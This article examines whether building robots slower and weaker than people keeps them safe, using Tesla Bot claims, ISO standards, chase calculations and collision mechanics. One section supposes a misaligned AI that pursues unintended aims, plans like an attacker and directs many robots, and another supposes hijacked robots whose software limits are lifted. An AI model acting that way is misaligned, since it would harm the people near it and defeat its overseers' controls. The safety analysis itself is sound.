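# Physical limits on robot speed and strength as a safety measure around humans

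## The proposal and the argument behind it

One way to make a robot safe near people is to build it slower and weaker than a person, so that anyone it endangers can run from it or overpower it. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, brought the idea to a wide public in August 2021, when he announced the Tesla Bot, a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body). Tesla was designing it "at a mechanical level, at a physical level" so that people could run away from it and "most likely overpower it", as Mihalascu reported in *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work* (2021).

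Tesla's slides gave the robot a height of 5 ft 8 in (1.73 m), a weight of 57 kg and a top speed of 5 mph (8 km/h). Morris (2021) reported in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* that it would carry 45 lb and lift 150 lb. CarsGuide gave these figures as a 20 kg carry and a 68 kg deadlift, a lift from the floor to a standing position. Musk argued that the robot would be safe largely because it was slow. Southwell (2021) quoted him more fully in *Human in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor for How Close Tesla Is*: "if you can run faster than that, it'll be fine".

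All of these numbers were targets. Tesla had no prototype to show and used a dancer in a robot costume instead, and Musk warned that the robot "probably won't work" at first. Southwell doubted the weight in particular, because 57 kg is near the bottom of the healthy range for a person of that height and the robot would also have to carry batteries.

### Weak robots, and strong ones that hit softly

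The idea is older than the Tesla Bot. In *Towards a personal robotics development platform*, Wyrobek, Berger and colleagues (2008) described a two-armed mobile robot whose joints give way when pushed. They wrote that the most critical challenge in personal robotics is keeping people safe while leaving the robot able to do useful work.

Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed the same trade-off with a robot arm called Blue, for largely different reasons. He said existing robots cost too much, were unsafe around people and were "not safe around themselves", because a robot that learns by trial and error will soon break itself. David Gealy, who built Blue with him, said the team wanted "the weakest robot that could still do really useful stuff". Manke (2019) quotes both men in *Meet Blue, the Low-Cost, Human-Friendly Robot Designed for AI*.

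In *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation*, Gealy, McKinley and colleagues (2019) started from a list of chores, such as unloading a dishwasher, folding laundry and opening doors, to work out how weak a useful robot arm could be. The arm they chose weighs 8.7 kg, moves at up to 2.1 metres per second and can hold 2 kg continuously at the middle of its reach. They estimate that a human arm can hold about 4 kg, though not for long.

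Blue is weaker than a person, but its strength is limited by heat in the motors, so the arm can push well beyond its 2 kg rating in a short burst before it has to cool down. Blue is also more responsive than a person. Its elbow can follow a back-and-forth command 7.5 times a second, compared with 2.3 for the human biceps.

Halodi Robotics, the Norwegian company now called 1X, took a different approach with its wheeled robot Eve. Eve has "human strength", according to Ansys' *Engineering a 'Soft Collision' Between Humans and Humanoid Robots* (2022), and needs it because the company had sold robots to a security firm, and secure buildings have heavy doors. Bernt Øivind Børnich, Halodi's chief executive, attributed the danger to a moving robot's energy and treated force as a separate matter. Kinetic energy is half a body's mass times the square of its speed (½mv²), so halving the speed cuts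 the energy to a quarter. A light arm that moves slowly can therefore push hard on a door and still deliver only a small blow.

Silicon Valley Robotics' *Halodi Robotics wins Innovation Award in SVR ‘Good Robot’ Industry Awards* put Eve's impact energy at less than a thousandth of that of comparable systems, but the figure warrants caution because it comes from an award notice. 1X now similarly advertises its home robot NEO as having low-energy movements and a soft body.

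Eve's makers gave up half of what Musk promised, that people could overpower the robot, because nobody can count on winning a struggle with a machine as strong as a person. They instead offered a robot that people could bump into without harm.

### From command to motion

A limit on speed or force must be applied somewhere in the chain from an instruction to a moving limb. An AI model at the top of the chain takes in camera images, and perhaps a spoken request, and produces a goal or a movement. A controller below it works out what each joint must do. The actuators at the bottom, which are motors with their gearing and transmission, move the joints.

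To move a robot's hand to a cup, the controller conventionally works in two steps, which Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes for one of its robots. It first computes the joint angles that would bring the hand to the cup (inverse kinematics), then the torque, or turning force, that each joint needs to reach those angles (inverse dynamics). In the robot Blue, a central computer sends torque commands 170 times a second, and a circuit at each motor adjusts the electric current, which determines the torque, 20,000 times a second to match. The force at the hand is the torque divided by the length of the limb, so 20 newton-metres at a shoulder produces 40 newtons at a hand half a metre away, about the weight of a 4 kg object.

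For a long time engineers wrote the controller by hand, but some makers now train it instead. The American robot maker Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that one neural network replaced 109,504 lines of its code. The network learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from practice in simulation. According to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, one layer turns goals into whole-body movements 200 times a second, and the trained controller beneath it handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

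An engineer can read a fixed program and trace what it will do when a sensor fails or a person steps in the way. A trained network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near a child", so the engineer learns what the network does mainly by testing it. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. When Figure showed its robot loading a dishwasher, The Decoder pointed out that the company had given no error rates and that nobody could tell how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

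A fixed program can be dangerous even if engineers can read it. Gealy called conventional industrial robots "moving statues" that will smash into a wall if commanded to go a centimetre past it. But they will do so every time, so an engineer can foresee the collision. Robots that learn from demonstrations or by trial and error also often hit things while learning, which was one of the reasons Gealy and colleagues gave for building an arm that yields.

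One way to regain some predictability is to let a learned model issue commands only to a separate low-level controller, which developers can check by itself. Many humanoid developers do this, as the Fauna Robotics team (2026) explains in *Fauna Sprout*. A physical limit acts further down the chain, at the motor. If a motor cannot produce more than a certain torque, that limit holds whether the command came from a sound program, a faulty network or an intruder.

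### Why engineers prefer safety in the machine itself

Safety engineers call this inherently safe design, which means removing or reducing a hazard through the design itself, without relying on guards, warnings or correct behaviour. It is the first step in the three-step method of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose machinery standards most of industry follows. The designer starts with the machine's own features, then adds guards and protective devices for the hazards that remain, and only then turns to manuals and warning signs. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial control equipment, the method aims to reduce the severity of harm, its probability, or both.

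The ranking comes from experience with how protections fail. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) explains that features of the machine itself are likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. For example, a worker can ignore the sign on a press that could crush a finger and wedge its guard open, but a press too weak to break a bone stays that way however careless the worker is. ISO has since replaced that edition, and its 2025 draft revision keeps the three steps.

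Designers can apply the same thinking to a robot's speed and strength. Tech Briefs describes a method in which the designer plots how fast the tip of the arm moves against how much the arm can carry, then draws the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. The designer then looks for a robot that falls on the safe side and can still do its job. Blue's designers did something like this informally when they asked how little strength the chores required.

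Whether a limit qualifies for the high rank depends on what enforces it. A motor too small to do damage clearly qualifies. A software cap on a strong motor seems more like a guard, because it protects people only while it stays in place.

### Accidents, hijacked robots and misaligned AI

Musk hoped nobody would ever need to run from the Tesla Bot, but in the remarks the press reported, he did not say what might go wrong, and at least three different things could.

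The most ordinary case is an accident, in which the robot hurts someone though nobody meant it to. It stumbles, misjudges a distance, or closes its hand at the wrong moment. In an accident, the robot does not look for a victim or adjust its behaviour when the victim moves away.

A hijacked robot takes its commands from an unauthorised person or program. Some companies advertise remote control as a feature of their home robots. 1X, for example, tells buyers of NEO that they can pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. Anyone who obtained the owner's access would presumably have the same control, and could choose the time and target of an attack and what the robot picked up.

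A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could cause harm without an intruder. The harmful commands would come from the robot's own model, by the normal route. Such a system might plan as a human attacker would, and it might direct many robots together or pursue its aims without robots.

Advocates of physical limits seem to have had different dangers in mind. Abbeel and Børnich talked about collisions, while Musk had spent years warning about AI. The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot that’s ‘intended to be friendly’* reported that in 2017 he gave the effort to make AI safe a five to ten per cent chance of success. At the Tesla Bot event he said that people "should be worried about AI", according to PYMNTS's *Get Ready To Meet Tesla’s Humanoid Bot Powered By Vehicle AI*. His listeners could reasonably have seen a robot they could outrun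 as an answer to that worry as well as to collisions.

### Six premises and two claims

Musk offered a few remarks and no worked-out argument. For a robot's slowness and weakness to keep people safe from all three dangers, the following would have to be true:

1. **People can outrun the robot and overpower it.** "People" has to include those who are likely to be near it, at home as well as in a factory.
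2. **Contact with the robot does not injure.** Someone who is asleep or looking the other way will not run.
3. **Its speed and strength are what make it dangerous.** Take them away, and the robot has no other means of doing serious harm.
4. **Nobody can lift the limits.** A hard limit lies in the physical parts, and raising it means changing them. A locked limit lies in a circuit or memory that nobody can alter remotely; Musk proposed a stop chip of this kind in 2022. A soft limit lies in software, where an update or an intruder could change it.
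5. **An AI system set on harm would have to act through such bodies.** If it had other means, weak robots would not hold it back.
6. **Makers will stay within the limits.** They would have to go on building weak robots even when customers ask for stronger ones.

The proposal can mean either of two things. The strong claim is that a robot that is slow and weak enough is safe without any other safety measures. For this to hold against all three dangers, all six premises must be true, because each rules out a way of causing harm that the other five allow. For example, a robot that a person can outrun might still injure her if it caught her by surprise, and a robot whose touch is harmless might still hold a door shut against someone too frail to push it aside.

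If the aim is only to prevent accidents, the argument doesn't need the premise about how an AI system would act, and the limits don't need to withstand an attacker. However, a faulty update could still raise a limit set in software.

The modest claim is that physical limits are one useful safeguard among several. Fauna Robotics makes a claim of this kind for Sprout, a humanoid that is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg. Its physical safeguards are low weight, limited joint torques and a soft exterior. Processors independent of the main computer detect faults and obstacles, and the software above them limits contact forces and steers the robot around people. The team claims only that these layers together allow daily operation "with less risk". Even on Sprout, software enforces some of the limits, such as the 12-newton limit on fingertip grip.

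The modest claim needs only weaker versions of four premises. Contact with a slower, weaker robot must injure people less often or less badly than contact with a faster, stronger one. Speed and strength must account for some of the danger. The limits must hold during the kind of failure they are meant for, and at least some makers must adopt them. The claim does not require that people be able to outrun or overpower the robot, and it can hold even if an AI system has other ways of doing harm. Unlike the strong claim, it also requires that makers and owners not drop other safeguards because the robot is weak.

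## Whether people could outrun or overpower a slower, weaker robot

Musk promised that people could run away from the Tesla Bot and most likely overpower it. In support, Tesla's slides listed a speed of 5 mph (2.24 m/s), a 68 kg deadlift and a 20 kg carry. Berry, in *Could you overpower or outrun Tesla's new robot if things went wrong?*, considered much the same figures and judged the Tesla Bot "neither a small nor weak robot". Which of them was right depends on what "outrun" and "overpower" mean, and on the person running.

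### What "slower" means

Top speed decides a long chase across open ground. In a kitchen, neither a person nor a robot has room to reach top speed, so acceleration matters more, but makers rarely publish acceleration figures. A robot that accelerates at 1 m/s² needs 2.2 seconds and 2.5 metres to reach 5 mph, while one that accelerates at 4 m/s² needs just over half a second and about 60 centimetres. If both have a top speed of 5 mph, the second robot reaches a person standing three metres away almost a second sooner.

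A robot can keep up its speed only until its battery runs down or its motors overheat, and humans used to have the advantage in endurance. The winner of the first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, took about 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Global Times' *Unitree's H1 robot hits 10 m/s sprint speed*. A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor steered itself to a win in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Its average speed was about 7 m/s.

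A robot that walks slowly can still move its hands faster than anyone can dodge. 1X lists a hand speed of 8 m/s for its home robot NEO, which walks at 1.4 m/s. At 8 m/s, a hand crosses half a metre in about 0.06 seconds, while a person needs roughly 0.2 seconds just to begin reacting to something they see.

A person can escape a robot only if they can react and reach safety before it catches them. Someone who could escape a robot in a park might therefore be caught by the same robot in a hallway.

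### What "weaker" means

Even a single limb's strength depends on the task. According to Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications*, the arm of Spot, a four-legged robot, can lift up to 11 kg, lift 5 kg continuously when extended half a metre, drag up to 25 kg across carpet, and clamp with a peak force of 130 newtons at the tip of its gripper.

The two lifting figures differ because one is for peak force and the other is for sustained force, which is limited by heat in the motors, as it is in Blue. Unitree, the Chinese maker of several of the fastest humanoids, rates the arms of its H2 series at about 15 kg peak and 7 kg sustained. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 50 kg for an instant and 30 kg sustained for its humanoid. Someone who reads only the sustained figure will underestimate the robot's strength in the first few seconds of a struggle, which may matter most.

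How much a robot can lift is also a poor guide to how hard it can pull. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included weightlifting and tug-of-war for the first time. TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026) reported that a team using the robot Tiangong won the heavyweight lifting title with only 16 kilograms. The same team came second in the tug-of-war. One of its engineers said that a single robot could apply about 500 newtons in the laboratory, roughly the weight of a 51 kg object, according to Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026). The figure is the team's own, and the team fitted a special hand and a weighted vest for the contest. Even so, a robot that can lift only 16 kilograms might be able to drag a person.

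The vest helped because friction at the feet limits how hard a standing body can push or pull horizontally. The limit is the body's weight times the coefficient of friction (F = μmg). With a coefficient of 0.6, a plausible value for rubber soles on an indoor floor, an 80 kg person can push with about 470 newtons before slipping. NEO weighs 30 kg and would slip at about 180 newtons, however strong its motors are, unless it braced itself against a wall. In a shoving match, a robot's low weight therefore helps the person more than weak motors do, and it is harder to change with a software update. A 25 kg child, however, would slip before NEO did.

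In a struggle, "weaker" has to mean that the particular person involved can push the robot away or break its hold before tiring, whatever position they start in.

### Than whom?

*Normal walking speed* (Bohannon and Andrews, 2011) pooled 41 studies of more than 23,000 healthy people. Men in their forties had the fastest ordinary pace, at 1.43 m/s, and women aged 80 and over had the slowest, at 0.94 m/s. *Sarcopenia* (Cruz-Jentoft, Bahat and colleagues, 2019), a European consensus on age-related muscle loss, treats a walking speed of 0.8 m/s or less, slower than any of these healthy groups, as a sign that the condition is severe.

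In *Assessing mobility characteristics and activity levels of manual wheelchair users*, Tolerico, Ding and colleagues (2007) attached loggers to American veterans' wheelchairs and found an average speed of 0.79 m/s in their home surroundings. British law limits powered wheelchairs to 4 mph (1.8 m/s) on the pavement. Both speeds are slower than that of the robot Musk described.

These are all ordinary travelling speeds, and most people can go faster when frightened. Adults tend to break into a run at about 2 m/s, so 5 mph (2.2 m/s) is a slow jog. Good norms for running are harder to find, mostly because few researchers measure sprinting in a cross-section of the public. *Faster top running speeds are achieved with greater ground forces not more rapid leg movements* (Weyand, Sternlight and colleagues, 2000) reports top speeds from 6.2 to 11.1 m/s among 33 physically active people of widely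 differing sprinting ability. People who never run would presumably be slower.

The shuttle run that many schools use as a fitness test starts at 8.5 km/h, slightly faster than the Tesla Bot's 8 km/h, and speeds up every minute. In the international norms that Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues (2017) compiled from more than a million children, a typical nine-year-old lasts roughly three minutes. So a healthy nine-year-old, unlike a toddler, could get away from the Tesla Bot at first, but would then need to reach a safe place.

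Strength varies even more than speed. *Grip strength across the life course* (Dodds, Syddall and colleagues, 2014) combined twelve British studies of nearly 50,000 people. Median grip peaked at 51 kg for men and 31 kg for women, or about 500 and 300 newtons. A ten-year-old's grip is around a third of the men's peak. By age 80, about a quarter of both sexes had a weak grip, defined as at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults of their sex.

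"Weaker than a person" could mean weaker than a 35-year-old man or weaker than an elderly woman. A robot that met the second standard would have to be much weaker, and it might not be strong enough for its job. Someone who buys a robot to carry the shopping or help a parent out of a chair needs strength that the household lacks.

### A chase at 5 mph

Suppose a robot moving at 2.24 m/s starts five metres behind someone who is already moving away at v m/s. The gap closes at 2.24 − v m/s, so the robot catches them after 5 ÷ (2.24 − v) seconds.

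A frail walker moving at 0.8 m/s has about 3.5 seconds before the robot catches them and covers less than three metres. An average walker at 1.3 m/s has about 5.3 seconds and covers seven metres. Both times are overestimates if people hesitate, because they assume that each person sets off immediately. If each loses a second to surprise, the robot catches the frail walker 2.9 seconds after it starts moving and the average walker after 3.9 seconds.

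A person jogging at 3 m/s is about 50 metres ahead of the robot after a minute. But the robot can cover about 8 km in an hour if its battery lasts, and many adults cannot jog for an hour. Someone who jogs for ten minutes and then stops has a lead of about 460 metres, which the robot closes in about three and a half minutes. That is plenty of time to lock a door or call for help, but too short for much rest.

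Most people would head for a door rather than run in a straight line until they were exhausted, and the distance to the door changes the result a good deal. With the same head start and a door three metres away, a person needs to move at only 0.84 m/s to get there before the robot, which most people who can walk could manage. If the door is ten metres away, they need 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk. They then have to shut the door, which won't stop a robot that can open it, and robot makers are working hard on that ability.

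The robot also has to keep track of the person. At the Beijing games, some fighting robots got up after a knockdown, could not find their opponents and wandered out of the arena, according to Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. A person might escape such a robot more easily by stepping behind a sofa than by running. This would be less likely to work against a hacker watching through the robot's cameras.

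How much the ability to outrun a robot matters depends on the danger. In an accident, a person only has to step out of the robot's way. A robot that has been hijacked or is controlled by a misaligned AI might chase people, but its controller has no reason to choose a fit person with a head start over someone who is slow or already within reach. Outrunning is therefore least reliable against deliberate pursuit, when people would need it most.

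### The factory rule of 250 mm/s

For decades, factories have slowed robots down so that people nearby can get away. A worker who programs an industrial robot often has to stand within its reach, guiding the arm from point to point with a handheld control. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, normally limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second during this work. According to the standard, the reduced speed should give people enough time either to move away from the hazardous motion or to stop the robot.

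If the arm moves unexpectedly at 25 centimetres per second and the worker takes a second to respond, it travels 25 centimetres. A separate standard, ISO 13855, assumes that people move their hands at up to 2 m/s when calculating how far a guard must be from a hazard. At that speed, the worker can pull a hand away eight times as fast as the robot approaches.

Musk's 5 mph is nine times the factory limit, and the Tesla Bot would cover more than two metres in that same second of hesitation. The factory rule also relies on conditions that a home cannot provide. The worker is trained, watches the arm, which is usually bolted to the floor, and holds a control with a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand in fright.

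So the precedent supports a narrower idea than Musk's. A very slow machine gives an alert person time to get clear, provided it is not pursuing them. If a home robot kept to 250 mm/s, even a person walking at 0.8 m/s would be three times as fast. But the robot would take 20 seconds to cross a five-metre kitchen, which may be why nobody advertises a home robot that slow.

### A struggle

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people try to restrain a powered humanoid, or break free from one, while it resists. The nearest research concerns robots that don't resist. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who blocked a wheeled robot's path and sometimes kicked or punched it. The robot was designed to give way and could not get past them, so the researchers programmed it to head for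 taller people.

Robot fighting at the Beijing games offers some indirect evidence. Liu Yiliang, a member of Peking University's team, said that humanoids could already serve as boxing partners to some extent, but that safety concerns prevented bouts between robots and people. Because robots consist mostly of rigid materials, he said, even one that weighs about as much as a person can hit hard (Global Times, *Real-world humanoid skills tested freestyle fighting at 2nd WHRG*, 2026). The remaining evidence has to come from mechanics and from fights between robots.

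A person trying to hold back a robot's arm has the most leverage when gripping it as far from the shoulder as possible. Unitree lists a maximum torque of 120 newton-metres for the arm joints of its H1-2. At a wrist 60 centimetres from the shoulder, that torque produces 200 newtons of force, which is less than a typical woman's grip strength and well within what most adults can push with their whole weight. At 30 centimetres from the shoulder, it produces 400 newtons. For the same reason, the robot can exert more force on a person it has pulled in close.

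Balance is the robot's clearest weakness. A rigid statue with the Tesla Bot's weight of 57 kg and feet 25 centimetres long would tip over if somebody pushed it at shoulder height with about 50 newtons, the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. A humanoid is harder to tip because it leans into the push and takes a step. The robots in the tug-of-war withstood hundreds of newtons, though they had braced themselves beforehand. Robots can also fall without being pushed. BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* describes an Optimus that knocked over some water bottles and fell backwards at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. BNT's *За първи път състезание по вдигане на тежести за хуманоидни роботи* reported that one of the four heavyweight lifters in Beijing lost its balance and rolled towards the judges' table.

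Tripping a biped is therefore a sensible plan, although a falling robot is dangerous to anyone beneath it. Developers now train robots to get up again, however, and the fighting rules in Beijing gave a robot ten seconds to do so. In ten seconds an average walker would get 13 metres away, and a robot moving at 5 mph would need another 14 seconds to catch up. By then the walker would be about 30 metres from where the robot fell, far enough to leave most homes.

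Hands are another weak point, at least at Tesla. The robots now coming off its line have fragile hands, according to a report by The Information relayed in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). Other makers may be further along. The Chinese team LinkerBot said that its 370-gram hand could support 50 kilograms, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Supporting a load is different from squeezing, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a man's 51 kg grip, but it does suggest that the advantage people get from robots' fragile hands is temporary.

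Robots have an advantage in a fight because they don't feel pain. People let go when something hurts, and much of self-defence relies on making an attacker want to stop. Twisting a robot's wrist only helps if the wrist breaks or the grip slips. A broken arm limits what a robot can do but doesn't hurt it, and several robots in the fighting finals got up and carried on with broken arms and legs.

Both a person and a robot arm weaken during a struggle. The arm loses strength as its motors heat up, and on Unitree's figures for the H2 series its capacity would fall from 15 kg to about 7 kg. It can then stay at that level, while a person's grip keeps weakening. Most people can hold on at half of full effort for only about a minute. The person's best chance probably comes after the arm has weakened and before their own hands give out, but nobody could be expected to time that. A person also couldn't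 expect to outlast the battery, since Boston Dynamics says Atlas can do two hours of heavy lifting on one charge and then change its own battery in three minutes.

All of this assumes that the person and the robot are upright and can see each other. A sleeping person has no head start and no footing, and a robot lying across them pins them with its full weight, however weak its motors are. A person in a bathroom or lift has no room to step back, and a robot with its back against the wall is no longer easy to tip. A hospital patient behind bed rails or a person strapped into a wheelchair can neither run nor wrestle, so the claim that they could "most likely overpower it" is false for any robot strong enough to do useful work.

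A fit adult who is awake and has room to move could probably overpower a 57 kg robot with the strength listed on Tesla's slides, or at least push it over and leave. This judgement is based on rough mechanics, and a few well-designed trials with padded robots could prove it wrong.

### How today's robots compare

The robot that Musk was describing, the Tesla Bot, is now called Optimus and still has no final specification. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla expects to deliver it to outside customers around the end of 2027 and is still changing parts of the design. The version in production is not the one Tesla plans to sell.

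MeteoWeb's *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (2026) gave the third-generation Optimus a weight of 57 kg and a walking speed of 12 km/h, but cited no Tesla document for either figure. If the speed is right, the robot is 50% faster than Musk said it would be. BGR gives the weight of an earlier version as 160 lb (73 kg). MeteoWeb also described the third generation's official presentation in Shanghai in March, but six months later Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) still treated images of it as a leak ahead of any unveiling.

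The weight of Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is also unclear. An older model weighed 45 kg, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, but the online catalogue Humanoid Guide lists two different weights for the current one on the same page. The figures for the G1, the smallest Unitree model here, are the company's own, as reported in Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*.

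In the table, a dash means there is no confirmed figure. The last column compares each robot with the 2021 figures and does not predict who would win a fight.

| Robot | Weight | Speed | Strength | Status of figures | Within the 2021 description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Bot (2021) | 57 kg | 2.24 m/s | carry 20 kg, deadlift 68 kg | target | – |
| Tesla Optimus (current) | 57 or 73 kg | 3.3 m/s | – | press reports, unconfirmed | unknown |
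| 1X NEO | 30 kg | walk 1.4 m/s, run 6.2 m/s | carry 25 kg, lift 70 kg, 8 kg per arm | claimed by 1X | no, far too fast |
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | 1.2 m/s | payload 20 kg | claimed by Figure | nearly; 4 kg too heavy |
| Atlas | 90 kg | unpublished | 50 kg instant, 30 kg sustained | claimed by Boston Dynamics | no, too heavy and too strong |
| Digit | 65 or 76 kg | 1.5 m/s | payload 15.8 kg | listed by Humanoid Guide, unverified | on speed and payload, not on weight |
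| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | above 2 m/s | joint torque up to 120 N·m | claimed by Unitree | borderline on speed |
| Unitree H1 | 47 kg | 3.3 m/s, "potential" above 5 m/s | joint torque up to 360 N·m | claimed by Unitree | no, too fast |
| Unitree H2 | 70 kg | – | 15 kg peak, 7 kg sustained per arm | claimed by Unitree | too heavy; speed unknown |

Figure 03 comes closest, and on speed it is safer than Musk's proposal because an average walker could outpace it. NEO weighs little more than half what the Tesla Bot was meant to weigh, which would make it easier to push over, but its claimed running speed matches the full sprint of the slowest person Weyand and colleagues tested. It is also the robot in the table most clearly intended for the home.

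The same five-metre chase comes out very differently at these speeds. The times assume that everyone is already moving at full speed.

| Person | Figure 03 (1.2 m/s) | Tesla Bot target (2.24 m/s) | Unitree H1 (3.3 m/s) | NEO (6.2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail walker or manual wheelchair user, 0.8 m/s | 12.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.9 s |
| Average walker, 1.3 m/s | escapes | 5.3 s | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
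| Powered wheelchair, 1.8 m/s | escapes | 11 s | 3.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Jogger, 3 m/s | escapes | escapes | 17 s | 1.6 s |

None of the speeds in these tables comes from an independent test. The measured speeds come from races and are much higher. In Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds and ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, People's Daily reported. The human record for 100 metres is 9.58 seconds, and the winning robot in 2025 took 21.50 seconds. An engineer at the centre that develops Tiangong partly credited stronger joints, which have spread across the industry within a year.

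Robots built for racing differ from household robots. The sprinters could not brake properly and slammed into a thick mat beyond the finish line, according to The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?*. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, adds that professional robot builders regard sprinting as the easy part. A flat track has no chairs or stairs to avoid. Indoors, most people could probably still dodge round a table better than Tiangong Ultra could.

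But the races do show that people can't assume a legged robot is slow. Four-legged robots can be fast too. Unitree's B2 exceeds 6 m/s and can carry more than 40 kg continuously, according to ICAR-CNR's *Unitree B2 Robot*.

A published speed is not necessarily the fastest a robot can go. Unitree's specification gives the H1 3.3 m/s, but in April 2026 the company released a video of an H1 passing a speed gauge at 10.1 m/s, with a caption saying the gauge might be wrong. That H1 differed from the one in the specification. It weighed 62 kg rather than 47, and NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint* reported that Unitree had removed parts of it, including the head. An earlier version of 1X's NEO was supposed to run at up to 12 km/h, according to heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*, and 1X now claims 22 km/h. Figure gives 1.2 m/s for its robot and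 does not say whether the motors or the software set that speed.

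## How much speed and force the human body tolerates

Many people a home robot would work beside could not outrun it or hold it off, so their safety depends on what happens when it touches them. Factories already have a method called power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for each region of the body. These limits also make it possible to estimate whether a robot moving at Musk's 5 mph would hurt someone it ran into.

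### Where the limits come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany measured where pain begins in 100 healthy adults, at 29 points on the body, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). They used an algometer, which slowly presses a probe into the skin and records the force. The probe was an aluminium block 14 mm square with rounded edges. Each volunteer stopped the test when the pressure became slightly painful.

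In 2016 ISO published a table of limits in ISO/TS 15066, its specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The same values now appear in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). The new edition also requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

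*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the table, which allows 65 newtons on the face, 110 on the abdomen, 140 on the chest or hand and 220 on the thigh. A 6.6 kg object weighs 65 newtons. These limits apply to quasi-static contact, which is slow or sustained pressure, as when a robot traps a hand against a tabletop. The limits double for transient contact, a blow of less than half a second from which the body part can recoil, because tissue withstands a short load better than a long one. The limits for the skull, forehead and face are the same in both kinds of contact.

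According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the pressure limits come from the Mainz study, while the force limits for blunt contact are preliminary estimates from earlier literature. The usual calculation of a safe speed relies on the force limits, so it rests on weaker evidence.

Behrens and colleagues ran tests on 112 volunteers, covering 28 points on the body, to replace the estimates. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense up before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage important nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions of the body, so the limit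 that protects a given share of workers depends on the mix of men and women among them.

All of these are limits on pain, and injury generally takes more force. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) pressed the same kind of block against 40 men. Pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part, and became unbearable at 90 to 430 newtons. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which injury began at roughly three times the force that caused slight pain.

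Even the highest average in Han's study, 107 newtons, is below every force limit in the ISO table except the one for the face. A robot could therefore stay within the force limit and still hurt someone if it touched them with something as small as a fingertip. This is why the standard has separate limits for pressure, which is force divided by area.

### From a pain limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends partly on the person, so a robot's designer can't control it directly. The standard therefore converts each force limit into a limit on the robot's speed, which the designer can control. It treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective mass of the robot, m_R, which is the share of its mass that takes part in the collision at the point of contact, and the effective mass of the body part, m_H. The spring represents the flesh, and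 its stiffness, k, is the force needed to compress it by a given distance.

Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, u, and at that moment the force is at its peak. The collision conserves momentum, so

m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × u

The robot's kinetic energy before the collision was ½ × m_R × v², and the two masses now share ½ × (m_R + m_H) × u². The difference has gone into the spring:

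energy in the spring = ½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²

A spring under a force F holds F² / 2k of energy. Setting the two expressions equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(k × m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H))

Replacing F with the highest permitted force, F_max, and solving for speed gives the limit:

v_max = F_max × √((m_R + m_H) / (k × m_R × m_H))

Zanella and colleagues show that the standard doesn't need to assume a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked. Descriptions of the standard, such as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023), say that it makes this assumption, and critics have objected that real collisions are rarely fully inelastic.

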